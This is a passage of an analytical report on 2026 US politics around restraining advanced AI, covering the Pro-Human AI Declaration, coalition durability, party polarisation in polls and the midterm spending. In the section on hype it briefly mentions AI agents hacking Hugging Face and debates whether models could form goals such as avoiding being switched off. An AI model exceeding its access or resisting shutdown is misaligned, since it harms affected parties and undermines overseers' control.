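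Signing a statement takes very little effort, though, and the signers did not have to say who would enforce the ban or what they would give up to get it.

### The meeting in New Orleans

The Institute was also working on a more ambitious text, which organisations would endorse alongside well-known individuals. In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to work on it. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), they did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. The group included conservative academics, church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump supporters. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Institute, had invited them after a trial meeting in Manhattan.

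The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 the Institute had brought researchers and companies together to write the Asilomar AI Principles, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who runs one of the Institute's programmes, told Nguyen that corporate interests, because of their size and funding, tended to take over such gatherings. Keeping companies out also made it harder to dismiss the result as industry hype, a common response to the 2023 extinction statement.

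Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, said the participants agreed surprisingly fast. At least 94 per cent of those present approved each position in the final text. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped draft the text. She said her union could press for child safety on its own, but lawmakers would be more nervous if it joined other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents.

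The Institute published the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, on 4 March. Its principles fall under five themes: human control of AI; limits on concentrated power; protection of childhood, family and community; personal liberty; and AI companies' responsibility for harm. The published text has 33 principles, although news reports such as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gave the number as 34.

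The first supporters included Weingarten's union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon and Rice signed again. Early reports also listed the AFL-CIO, but the signer was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. Nguyen's article includes a correction. The list has since grown to more than 200 entries, but some organisations appear twice and many are small businesses, so its length is a poor measure of its influence.

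### Thirty-three principles and several silences

Anyone who endorses the Declaration endorses a ban on superintelligence as well as labels for AI-generated content, data rights, a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal penalties for some executives. A parent who cares only about chatbots cannot endorse it without accepting all of these measures.

In practice the package is loose, because it lists principles and commits nobody to a bill. Unlike a legislator voting on a bill, an endorser can attach a reservation. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) prints one from the Project Liberty Institute, which expects the provisions on liability and competition to need more work.

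The 94 per cent figure also applies to each principle separately, so it doesn't show how many people would accept all 33. If 6 per cent of people objected to each principle and their objections were unrelated, only about 13 per cent (0.94³³) would accept the whole list. The real share was surely much higher, since most principles did better than 94 per cent and the same few people may have objected to several.

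The Institute's poll has the same limit. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a February survey in which 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. Sixty-nine per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, and 73 per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI. Answers to such pairs depend heavily on how the pollster words the alternative. None of these figures measures support for the 33 principles together.

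Some of the most disputed subjects are missing:

- **Data centres.** The Declaration has no principle on their electricity, water or location. Opposing them would please many local campaigners but could alienate unions whose members build them.
- **Bias.** Algorithmic discrimination was central to the objections of 2023, but many conservatives now regard the subject as a left-wing cause. When his compromise failed, Cruz blamed "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to "mandate woke AI".
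- **Copyright.** The text gives people rights over personal data used in training but does not mention artists' work, although SAG-AFTRA signed it.
- **Jobs.** The preamble condemns a "race to replace" people, and one principle calls for shared prosperity. Nothing in the text would restrict layoffs, tax automation or strengthen unions.
- **Extinction.** The word does not appear, even though the organisers have warned about extinction for years.

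The meeting was confidential, so outsiders can only guess at the reasons for the omissions. The first four make sense if the drafters wanted to avoid subjects on which left and right disagree. Extinction was also left out, but the ban on superintelligence stayed in, so people worried about extinction got their main demand into the text without making anyone else endorse their reason for it. The text hardly links extinction risk to present-day harms in its message, but it clearly links them in its demands.

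### From signatures to an Assembly

A few members tried to turn the agreement into a cross-party organisation. Humans First, which endorsed the Declaration, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety. In March it held a meeting in a New York church, where the attendees included engineers worried about creativity and neighbours worried about electricity prices. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that half an hour into the meeting David Sacks, who helped shape White House AI policy, attacked the group online as "a censorship power play".

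A month later Humans First became a purely conservative group under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who had helped organise the rally of 6 January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer says of the cross-party version, "In theory, it was a great idea", but left and right used different language and worked in different ways. In May the group published a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters asked him to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release.

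That demand resembles the Declaration's call for independent oversight, so the split may have done the campaign little harm. Conservatives could now hear the case from someone they trusted. But Leicht's worry about astroturf came true. Some Trump allies pointed to the group's early funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation associated with AI safety, and suspected that wealthy donors had presented someone else's programme as conservative. Kremer replied that her organisation had taken no money from the foundation's main donor.

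Other members campaigned for the Declaration in their own terms. Ekō's public petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), presents the Declaration as a defence against billionaires such as Musk and Altman, and adds a complaint about rising energy bills, which the Declaration does not mention. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. It also agreed to help Florida's government train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from companion chatbots, an example of frame extension by a group that began by focusing on extinction risk.

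Unions also continued to act separately. The AFL-CIO held its own meeting on AI and jobs in March (Bloomberg Government, *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand*, 2026). In April, union leaders appeared with Bernie Sanders to ask for an AI rollout that puts workers in charge (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026), which is a different goal from a pause.

The largest joint event was the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Institute hosted in Washington on 15 September 2026. Several hundred people attended. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, lists Sanders, Bannon, Blackburn, Weingarten, the Archbishop of San Francisco and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals among the speakers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears, was also due to speak.

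The speakers wanted stronger oversight but proposed different ways to get it. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and wanted Trump to act on his own authority. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips, which could make Sanders's treaty harder to negotiate.

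Two speakers had faced, or expected to face, the question of whether to accept partial wins. Weingarten praised an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. The agreement is useful to teachers but does not limit how powerful Microsoft's models become. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, took a harder line. She told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect children on social media.

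On the day of the Assembly, more than 50 organisations launched a separate body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Its members come from technology, investment and philanthropy as well as advocacy, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition has a chief executive and plans to coordinate policy, test messages and work with countries other than the United States and China. It also plans to design its own "Pro-Human AI Stack", so some of its work is about building better AI rather than restraining it.

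Besides signing the Declaration, its supporters have cooperated by drafting a text, sharing a stage, promoting a petition and setting up an overlapping organisation with staff. However, most of the effort to change laws still seems to come from individual members with their own bills and letters, and Curi judged it "far from settled" whether the alliances would produce policy.

### The left's argument about hype

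Coxon's resignation also reopened the dispute of 2023. He warned that companies were gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Many on the left dismissed these claims as "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

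The British writer Richard Seymour gives the fullest version in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but argues that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. When researchers say that a model has a goal, they are describing a regular pattern in its behaviour. Seymour argues that people who tell the extinction story treat this description as a real cause that can produce new goals, such as avoiding being switched off. He thinks the story helps the companies anyway, because a machine that could destroy humanity sounds worth enormous investment. It also gives people who consider themselves responsible a reason to build the machine before someone worse does.

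In the same magazine, Branko Marcetic argued in *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that exaggerated claims had encouraged the use of unready systems in war and health care. The science writer Philip Ball took a similar view of the industry's motives in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing extinction as a story the AI industry had imposed.

Leigh Phillips replied to the hype argument in a Jacobin article, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips grants that the technology industry has a record of hype and that earlier prophecies of doom failed, but argues that false alarms do not rule out a real danger and that a warning can be true even if it serves a company's interests. Many of those who call for precautions have no stake in selling AI, including independent academics and the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to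 the banking system. Phillips adds that people can doubt extinction and still conclude that advanced AI is far more dangerous than the sceptics admit.

The break-ins of 2026 strengthen this reply. A system without inner goals can still do harm if it reliably behaves as though it had them. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the harm did not depend on whether they "wanted" to. Seymour's point about who benefits is harder to answer, because in November investors put more than $81 billion into Anthropic, a company that warns about the dangers of its own technology.

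People on both sides of this quarrel can still make the same demand. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), by Garrison Lovely, treats existential risk as a reason to take on the industry's concentrated power. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why private companies should have so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction.

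Émile Torres, a well-known critic of longtermism, is a clearer example. Longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, has led many people to work on extinction risk. Yet in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) opposes the race on democratic grounds, arguing that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent.

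Sceptics like Seymour are harder to recruit. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy loses nothing if a government bans it, but has little reason to campaign for the ban.

### The split over Anthropic

People who believe AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether a company can reduce that risk by building powerful AI carefully. Anthropic's chief executive signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in 2023. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center published a statement calling the company unsafe.

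*The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter. The share sale went ahead and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

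The signers include Tegmark and Nate Soares, who want superintelligence stopped, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. They also include Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, or advocate of faster AI development. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes another unexpected signer, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models openly.

They could all sign because the statement names an opponent but no remedy. An accelerationist can read "self-serving regulation" as a complaint about too much regulation, while Soares can read it as one about rules too weak to stop anyone. Safety researchers who remain at Anthropic, as Hubinger does, presumably think they can do more good inside the company. So the statement gained the Center some unlikely allies but divided it more clearly from people who share its fears.

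### Which of these can last

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of sociological research on why some coalitions last longer than others, finds that members of a loose alliance need less shared ideology than members who meet often and plan together. In the late nineteenth century, American farmers, temperance campaigners and a consumers' league all fought against impure food. The farmers blamed big business in the East, the temperance campaigners thought bad food led to drink, and the consumers' league appealed to women's role in protecting the home. The historian of that campaign concluded that these different reasons helped to widen the coalition.

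Organisations need more than agreement to work together, however. *Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006) compared successful and failed attempts to build alliances for the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. It found that common interests and a common frame were necessary, but that each group also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources and make credible promises to contribute its share and help settle disputes.

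By this standard, the campaign against preemption had the strongest basis while it lasted. Its members faced an immediate threat, shared one goal and each had something to contribute, such as a governor's influence or a parent's testimony. But coalitions that form against a threat tend to dissolve when it goes away. Van Dyke and Amos cite an American antiwar coalition that broke up after Democrats won the White House, because many members had seen Republican leaders as the problem. The coalition against preemption is thus unlikely to become a permanent organisation, though its members could quickly revive it if Congress tried preemption again.

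The superintelligence statement can last for years because its signers do not have to do anything to maintain it. For the same reason, it has little power until other people use it to campaign for a law. The statement against Anthropic looks the least durable because its signers are united by opposition to one company, and many of them would disagree with each other over a bill to restrain AI.

The Declaration is safest as a loose alliance, because its members can go on using separate arguments, as the pure food campaigners did. It also has people with ties to several groups, such as Tegmark. Van Dyke and Amos call such people bridge builders and say their importance "cannot be overstated". The Pro-Human AI Coalition will probably face more strain, because its members have to work together on policy.

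Money could cause trouble for both. The Future of Life Institute organised the Declaration, paid for advertisements and hosted the Assembly. An alliance of Wisconsin unions and environmentalists lasted ten years, relying largely on staff and other support from the unions, and collapsed after that support declined. Rich partners can also change what poorer ones ask for. The Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main aim, autonomy, to win the support of international groups such as Greenpeace. Parents or workers might similarly talk more about superintelligence than they would have chosen to.

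Subjects that members agreed to ignore can also become unavoidable. Feminists for Life, an American group opposed to abortion, worked with other feminist organisations on equal rights and domestic violence in the early 1970s. After the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling on abortion made the subject central to feminism, the group had more trouble finding partners. The Declaration's supporters could similarly find it harder to work together if candidates or Congress forced them to take a side on data centres.

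This research is of limited use for understanding an alliance that stretches from Bannon to Sanders, because Van Dyke and Amos found surprisingly few studies of right-wing coalitions, and much less evidence on what makes coalitions succeed than on how they form. A serious offer from Congress would test the Declaration better than any theory. Legislators might, for example, offer strong protections for children in exchange for overriding state laws on catastrophic risk. Garcia's answer to Curi suggests that she would refuse, but the other groups that signed for the sake of children would have to make their own decisions.

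## Party politics and polarisation over AI

Bannon and Rice are both listed as supporters of the Declaration, but few voters read such lists. People who know little about a policy often judge it by which politicians support it. If Republican leaders come to oppose restraint while Democratic leaders support it, campaigners could have majority public support and still fail to get a federal law passed, since that normally takes 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

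### How an issue becomes partisan

An issue polarises in stages. Leaders of the two parties take opposite sides in public, and news reports pass on these signals, known as elite cues. Voters who follow politics closely learn them first. Some change their minds to match their party, and others who had no opinion adopt the party's. Once enough people have done this, the position becomes a sign of which party someone belongs to. Changing one's mind then feels disloyal, and people judge new evidence by which side it helps.

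Climate change became a partisan issue in the United States. In the late 1990s, roughly half of each party told the pollster Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. *A Widening Gap* (2008), by the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, reported that by 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Their later study, *The Politicization of Climate Change* (2011), used ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that the parties kept moving apart. Better-educated Democrats worried more about the climate than other Democrats did. Among Republicans, education made much less difference and sometimes went with less worry. This suggests that Republicans did not doubt the science simply because they knew little about it, since the best educated would then have doubted it least. Educated people are also the most likely to know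 what their party's leaders think, which may explain the pattern.

*Party Cues in the News* (2021), by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, analysed decades of American news about climate change and found that Republicans' doubts tended to grow after coverage of Democratic politicians' views. This suggests that many Republicans were reacting against Democratic leaders more than they were following their own. The order of events can't prove this, because Democrats may talk more about the climate when the argument is already intensifying. If this explanation is right, a campaign that wins over one party's leaders can lose the other party's voters even when those voters' own leaders stay silent.

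### AI polls by party

The table lists polls on AI in date order. YouGov's figures appear in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), and the Pew Research Center published its own in November 2025. In May 2026 Axios reported the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of companies by reputation. *Trump and AI* (2026) is an online survey of 1,007 likely voters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC.

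| When and who | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, YouGov | Wants more regulation of the AI industry | 83% (Harris supporters) | 66% (Trump supporters) |
| June 2025, Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| May 2026, Axios Harris | Opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | 35% | 44% |
| May 2026, Axios Harris | Expects AI to harm their career opportunities and wages | 40% | 32% |
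| 15–16 September 2026, *Trump and AI* | Puts safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% |
| 15–16 September 2026, *Trump and AI* | Approves of Trump's handling of AI | 4% | 40% |
| 24–28 September 2026, AP-NORC | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The rows don't form a trend, because each reports answers to a different question. Republicans were the more worried party in earlier Pew surveys, so the near tie in 2025 was a change. Some of the smaller gaps may also be due to chance. If about a third of the people in the *Trump and AI* survey belonged to each party, sampling error alone could produce a gap of around six points, and the gap on safety is seven.

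Question wording also affects the totals. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. In Pew's latest survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle option. All five surveys still found more negative views of AI than positive ones.

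Pollsters disagree much more about how much AI matters to voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. Alex Bores, a Democrat who had run for Congress on AI safety and lost, had just launched the group that commissioned the poll, and he had no reason to want that result. Less than two months later, 56 per cent of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, because AI was in the news all autumn. But the exit poll asked about AI directly, which usually raises the figure. The question also combined AI with data centres, so people who voted over their electricity bills and people who feared superintelligence would have given the same answer.

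### Risk, companies, rules and China

Democrats and Republicans differ least about whether AI is dangerous. In AP-NORC's survey, about eight in ten adults, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a September poll for Politico in which 63 per cent of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, a majority that would be hard to reach without many Republicans.

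Republicans and Democrats have also moved further apart in their views of AI companies. Republicans gave OpenAI a reputation score 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Trump administration over military uses of its models, had a gap of only 1 point and ranked 15th overall, against OpenAI's 68th. The quarrel may have lost Anthropic some of the goodwill that Republicans felt towards its rivals, but the poll did not cover people's reasons.

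A 17-point gap between the parties on AI rules already existed in September 2024, before Trump returned to office. Republicans tend to be warier of regulation in general, but AI was the industry Trump's supporters most wanted to regulate among the 40 YouGov asked about. Trust in the regulator also depends on who is in power. In 2025, with Republicans running the government, Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the country to regulate AI effectively.

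The parties disagree more sharply over China. AP-NORC found that they agree on promoting innovation but disagree about whether competing with other countries should be a priority. Respondents to Politico's poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk of destruction. Trump's voters were especially likely to put staying ahead of other countries first.

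This makes support for a slowdown look very different from one poll to the next. AP-NORC asked only whether AI was moving too fast, and 64 per cent agreed. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an October poll opposed companies building superintelligence. The news outlet Transformer headlined its own December poll "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". Politico's question included a downside of the slowdown, as any opponent of a real bill would. A campaign that relies on the other polls may lose much of its support once someone raises competition with China.

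### The clash of September 2026

Trump had taken a side on AI long before autumn 2026. He revoked President Biden's order on AI when he took office in January 2025, and by December he was promising to do everything he could to promote the technology in an election year (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, called for a slower pace, which gave him something specific to reject.

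He did so on 13 September during a visit to Ireland. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) quotes him dismissing the warnings as the work of "a lot of negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He also said, "Whoever wins AI wins." David Sacks, his former AI adviser, responded by telling the companies to slow themselves down. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed that the companies didn't need Congress to slow down, and he rejected an emergency moratorium. But he proposed a summit of company heads and political leaders, and offered to recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution".

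Vice President JD Vance distrusted the AI companies' motives. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him saying that their requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse". Vance thinks heavy rules would help China and protect the biggest companies from smaller competitors. Baker and other critics on the left made much the same argument about protecting big companies when they criticised the extinction statement in 2023. Vance objects mostly to the people giving the warning, so campaigners with no ties to the industry might persuade his supporters more easily than a company's chief executive would.

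Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Sanders and Casar wanted their ban on superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a committee with the power to demand evidence, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a priority, while its leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, convened his members to discuss the options. That month, the party signalled to its voters that AI was alarming but gave them no clear cue on whether to support a pause.

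Republicans were also divided. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said the warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's existential risk. John Thune, the party's leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

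The *Trump and AI* survey, conducted two and three days after the president's remarks, found that 77 per cent of Republican voters approved of his performance overall but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI, while 42 per cent were unsure. When asked what he put first, 42 per cent said innovation, 28 per cent said safety and the rest didn't know, so many had not yet learned where he stood. Two weeks later, more than half of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly.

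The climate record suggests the gap could grow as people learn where their leaders stand. But it may not, because people sometimes keep opinions they formed before their leaders spoke, particularly opinions that come from their own work or neighbourhood. AP-NORC's survey also found little loyalty to either party on AI. Twenty-three per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither.

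### What the midterms showed

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first general elections in which groups formed to influence AI policy spent heavily. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million of independent spending, which is advertising and other campaigning that groups don't coordinate with a candidate. The industry's side spent $27.9 million of it, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. The main groups had different backers and aims:

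| Group | Backers and aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president; one light federal law in place of state laws | Lost the three competitive races it chose, all with Republicans; won in safe seats and with one Florida Democrat |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Pro-AI conservatives | All three of its Senate Republicans lost |
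| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million; binding safety rules with support from both parties | Its four Democrats won; four of its five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic strategists; opposition to the AI industry's power | All six of its targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions; making AI money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |

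Gage calls the last two groups populists, and their perfect record was widely repeated after the election. The 11 defeated targets were ten people, because both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats from their opponents. Gage cautions that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the national swing to the Democrats.

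A simple check suggests that the wave explains most of it. Gage names 24 candidates whom these five groups supported or opposed. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gives the right result for 22 of them. The exceptions are Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican whom Public First supported, and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by the industry's network beat the Republican backed by the safety network. Rogers lost in Michigan too, although he had called for a slowdown and a pro-AI group had spent about $1 million to help him.

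The money could still have moved a few thousand votes in a close race. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar districts with and without the advertisements, but the groups often chose districts because they already expected to win or because a rival group was spending there.

Public First supported candidates from both parties so that the issue would not become identified with either one. It finished the year with four new or returning Democratic allies and one Republican. Safety-minded Republicans may have lost for reasons other than their views on AI, but fewer of them are in Congress to negotiate with than Public First had hoped.

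Votes on data centres are better evidence of what people think about AI, because no candidate's party appeared beside the question. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Lori Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts who writes such rules, takes these results as a public demand for rules on AI. Her reading goes too far. A measure reaches the ballot mainly where people already object to a project, so 40 out of 41 is not an estimate of national opinion. People who voted to restrict a building near their homes also expressed no view on how powerful the models inside it should be.

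### Which present harms divide the parties

Concern about human control of AI is nearly equal between the parties, so extinction risk is not very partisan to begin with. A campaign that links it to a more partisan present-day harm may become more partisan too, so the choice of harm matters.

Concern about jobs adds hardly any partisan division. AP-NORC found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to protect workers. The gap in what they expect for themselves was 8 points in the Axios Harris poll, much smaller than the 22-point gap on the speed of development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota fears self-driving trucks could take his route. The remedies could still divide people, because a Republican who wants to protect workers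 may not want a tax on automation or stronger unions. This is presumably why the Declaration left both out.

On protecting children, politicians' behaviour is the best guide to where the parties stand. Blackburn, a conservative Republican, abandoned a deal on preemption because she thought it failed to protect children. The conservative Institute for Family Studies (2026) has cited its own polling, in which Americans rejected preemption by three to one. Opponents of children's laws come from both parties and usually object to age checks or limits on speech.

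Data centres are harder to classify. The results were so lopsided that many Republican voters must have supported the local measures. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42 per cent of registered voters called limits on data centres very important or the most important issue to them. But AP-NORC found a clear party gap on whether minimising environmental harm should be a government priority. Talking about carbon emissions can therefore divide a town that would unite over electricity bills, noise and local consent. In the British message test, environmental harms did most to make people act. An American campaign that used that theme could gain committed supporters but lose the Republicans it needs for a federal law.

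### Whether linking caused the divide

Some people who oppose linking fear that it will turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. The parties moved apart on some questions between 2024 and 2026. Broad coalitions formed in that period, but Trump also returned to power and sided with the industry. Timing alone can't separate these two explanations, so it helps to consider which questions each would divide the parties on.

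If linking had caused most of the polarisation over AI, the issues campaigners linked to extinction risk should have lost support among Republicans, as should extinction risk itself. Republican support has not fallen much on workers or human control. Republican views on the environment fit the explanation better, but Americans had been divided over the environment for decades before anyone proposed linking it to AI.

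If the president's position caused most of the partisan divide, the gaps should be widest on questions that involve him or his main argument, which is roughly what the polls found. The parties differ by 36 points on approval of his handling of AI and by 22 on views on speed, and they are also divided on competition with other countries. This is not conclusive, because partisans give opposite answers about any president's performance, and Republicans may have cared more about China and less about regulation before Trump said anything on AI. The 17-point gap of 2024 also existed before he could give any cue as president.

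Democratic leaders may also have been following voters. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes the party turning existing anxiety about AI into a rallying cry. Democrats' view of OpenAI had already worsened relative to Republicans' by May, months before most of the party's leaders treated AI as urgent.

Campaign money is a weaker explanation for polarisation. Leading the Future had raised $125 million to oppose supporters of regulation in both parties, according to GZERO Media, and Public First also spent on both sides. Anton Leicht, who warned against building a mass movement, thinks the main effect was to frighten politicians away from the subject. His example in *The Flood* is Bores, a safety champion who lost a Democratic primary in New York despite $19 million in support. Party leaders encouraged members to take no position on AI,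 and some candidates took none. This silence doesn't polarise voters, although it leaves Trump as the loudest voice Republicans hear on AI. The populist groups could have a different effect, because nearly everyone they attacked was a Republican.

The president's position explains the partisan gap better than linking extinction risk to present-day harms does, and part of the gap predates both. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same AI slowdown to different groups, mentioning jobs or the environment in some versions and a politician's name in others. McConnell's experiment with the name of the Green New Deal did something similar for climate policy.

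Leicht thinks linking has also done a different kind of political harm. In 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which would have turned the strongest state laws on powerful models into federal law and strengthened the government's testing centre. In return, companies would have got preemption of many state laws. Prominent AI safety groups opposed the bill, and one ran ads against Trahan that did not discuss what it would do for safety. One of the ads ended with a candlelit vigil for dead children. Leicht argues that these groups had tied themselves to the alliance that defeated preemption in 2025, whose unions and child-safety groups would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on catastrophic risk.

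That alliance included people from both parties, so it obstructed a bipartisan deal without making AI more partisan. Leicht concedes that the draft would probably have failed anyway. The safety groups had also bet that waiting would bring a better offer, and that bet has looked sounder since November. Trahan now says she is strengthening the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte. Her new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require reports of near misses as well as accidents, and let the government pause a model. It would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

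### Positioning for 2028

The midterms gave Democrats power in Congress before they had agreed on an AI policy. Transformer's report *The fight to shape Democrats' 2028 AI policy* describes a wave of new campaigns trying to influence the party. In November a Democratic group began looking for ways to answer voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Some of the populists have close ties to the party. One of Tomorrow Together's leaders, for example, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, as Gage notes. Another populist group, Who Decides, organises supporters but does not spend money on candidates.

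These populists and the AI safety groups diagnose the problem differently. According to Gage, the populists believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Public First believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that both parties have to take responsibility for the issue. A Democratic candidate can use both arguments in one speech, and Trahan does something close to that. She wants Congress to start by turning the agreement on catastrophic risk into law, but adds that people expect more than the prevention of a disaster, and mentions jobs and responsibility for harm caused by AI agents. The two diagnoses would conflict over a company such as Anthropic, which funds safety campaigns with the kind of money that the populists want candidates to refuse.

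If Democrats combine all these aims in one party programme, Republicans could come to see restraint as a Democratic cause, as they did with the Green New Deal. The reaction Merkley and Stecula describe would then add to Trump's influence. Democrats have a reason to take that risk, because an issue that embarrasses the president is useful in an election even if it makes a bipartisan law less likely.

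Democratic candidates who want to slow AI down may also have a response to concerns about China. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites reports that the Trump administration worked to transfer hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to suppliers of the Chinese military. These candidates can now accuse Republicans of helping China catch up. That attack might make Republican voters doubt the administration without making them more supportive of a pause, because it assumes the race with China is worth winning.

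Among likely Republican candidates, Vance has the clearest record. He warned European leaders against heavy regulation in February 2025 and has said that AI "will never replace human beings". Other Republicans are trying to support safety without giving up the race. Congressman Nathaniel Moran titled his contribution to Transformer's election series *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. Leicht wants many more groups that can make the case to one political camp in its own terms, including conservatives who think about national security and would never work with the existing safety organisations. Kremer's Humans First already does this for Trump's supporters.

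An analyst quoted by GZERO Media suggested watching for a politician who makes AI their signature issue and uses it to dominate a party, as Trump did with trade. Republican leaders had favoured free trade for decades before he turned many of their voters against it, so a party's position can reverse when a new leader takes a different one. A Republican who campaigned for an AI slowdown in the 2028 primaries would be appealing to a party in which 54 per cent already think AI is moving too fast.
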